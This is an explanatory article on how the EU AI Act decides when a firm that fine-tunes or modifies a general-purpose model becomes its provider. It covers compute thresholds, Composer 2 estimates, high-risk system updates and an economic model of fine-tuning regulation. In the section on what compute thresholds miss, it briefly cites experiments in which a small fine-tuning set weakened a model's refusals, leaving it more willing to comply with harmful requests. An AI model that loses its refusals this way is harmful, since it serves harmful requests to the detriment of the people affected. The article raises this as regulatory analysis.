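The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

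The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will exceed this threshold only in exceptional circumstances. If a firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

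A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold must document them, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The Commission counts all of the original provider's own updates as part of the same model, however large they are, and the provider has to keep its documentation current. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing the risks. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, the Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding which company made the modification.

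### A small update and Composer 2

Pretraining Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 100 million tokens takes 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/52,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, a firm would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens and spend about $2 million on chip rent.

The threshold can also depend on whether a firm can estimate the computation used to train its base model. Thomson Reuters used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to continue pretraining its Qwen model. If the original pretraining used 15 trillion tokens, about as many as K2's, the threshold would be 25 times that amount. But a firm that couldn't estimate the original computation, and whose base model had no systemic risk, would have to use the fixed figure. If it did as much continued pretraining as Thomson Reuters, it would reach 60% of that figure before starting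 reinforcement learning.

Composer 2 is probably far above the threshold. If three quarters of its computation came after Kimi K2.5, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, the modification used three times as much computation as the base model, or nine times the threshold. Under EU rules, Cursor would then be the provider of a new model. The Commission also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its total training took more than 10^25 FLOP, including the training of any weights the developer started from. Composer 2's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the rough estimate given earlier.

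The main uncertainty is whether Cursor measured its share in FLOP, as the Commission does, or in chip time. Measuring in chip time makes reinforcement learning look larger. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights, which might exclude generating rollouts altogether. If Cursor measured chip time, its reinforcement learning might not reach the threshold alone, but its very large continued pretraining might.

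### What a computation threshold misses

A threshold on computation is easy to apply because a firm can estimate its computation before training starts. The one-third rule covers projects large enough to produce a substantially new model and spares small firms the paperwork. It also treats large and small models alike, because the computation needed to process a given amount of text rises with the number of active parameters in both the original training and the modification.

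But computation is a poor measure of danger. The 1,600 examples that weakened refusals in Cao's experiments probably contained fewer than a million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions, so the training took less than a millionth of the original computation. A firm could also exceed the threshold by training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text without making the model more dangerous.

The guidelines don't specify whether a modifier has to add up many small updates. The answer makes no difference to most firms, because a firm training on 100 million tokens a month would need more than 4,000 years to reach the threshold on K2. But a firm that trained on a billion tokens every five hours would reach it in about three years, or in seven months at five billion tokens per update. If each update counts separately, such a firm could keep changing the model indefinitely without becoming its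 provider.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change in behaviour instead. Their method, from a study for the Commission's research centre, would score the original and modified models on several broad abilities and add up the absolute differences. Ten updates that each lowered one score by a point would give a total of ten, so small changes in the same direction would count in full. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

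This measure would have missed much of the damage described above, because a model can keep all its abilities and still comply with harmful requests more often than before. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a measure of such tendencies but leave it to future work. A rule based on behaviour would also require a modifier to test its model before knowing whether the rule applied.

### Small updates to high-risk systems

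Even a small update can have legal consequences if the model is part of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that such a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment didn't anticipate and that affects compliance with the safety requirements or alters the system's purpose. By June 2026, EU lawmakers had agreed to delay the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

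The law lets a provider describe planned retraining in the original assessment, and changes within the stated limits don't require a new one. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A provider may therefore have to set limits on test results and check every update against them.

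Under general EU product guidance, a provider that needs a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. With fine-tuning, it is difficult to know which aspects those are. For example, a provider wouldn't expect training on code to affect stereotypes in the model's output, and would need a test to find out whether it had.

Updating one system can also affect others that use its output. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that predicts how risky an operation will be, and two other systems use its scores to advise on anaesthesia and monitor patients afterwards. A planned update improves the predictions for elderly patients. The other two systems, though unchanged, may then receive scores unlike those they were tested on.

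### An economic model of regulation

Rules can also affect how much firms spend on fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of one provider and two competing firms that fine-tune its model. The provider first sets prices for fine-tuning and use. Each firm then decides how much data to train on, after which both set prices for their products. A firm's product quality is q = α + V, where α is the quality of the original model and V is the amount of data. Demand for the first firm's product is

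d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ_p(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and θ_p and θ_q measure how strongly customers respond to differences in price and quality.

Policies that increase price competition, such as clearer price labels, benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices leave a firm with less to gain from improving its product, so it fine-tunes less, and consumers may lose more from the lower quality than they gain from the lower price. Computing subsidies benefit consumers only when these costs are low. Policies that increase competition on quality, such as bans on misleading claims about AI products, always benefit consumers. As computing gets cheaper, policies that increase price competition may stop helping consumers, and subsidies may start to help them.

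The result depends on assumptions that don't fit all fine-tuning. Training costs in the economic model rise with the square of the amount of data, so doubling the data quadruples the cost, but in a real training run it only doubles the computation. There is only one provider, so firms can't switch to an open-weight model. Firms also fine-tune only once, so the economic model can't be used to study how regulation affects how often they update.

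The model also measures consumers' gains from price and quality, but not safety. Mandatory tests would add a cost to each update that depends little on the amount of data, whereas all the model's training and data costs rise with that amount. The model therefore can't show whether a testing requirement would make firms update less often, or whether the safety benefit would justify the delay.
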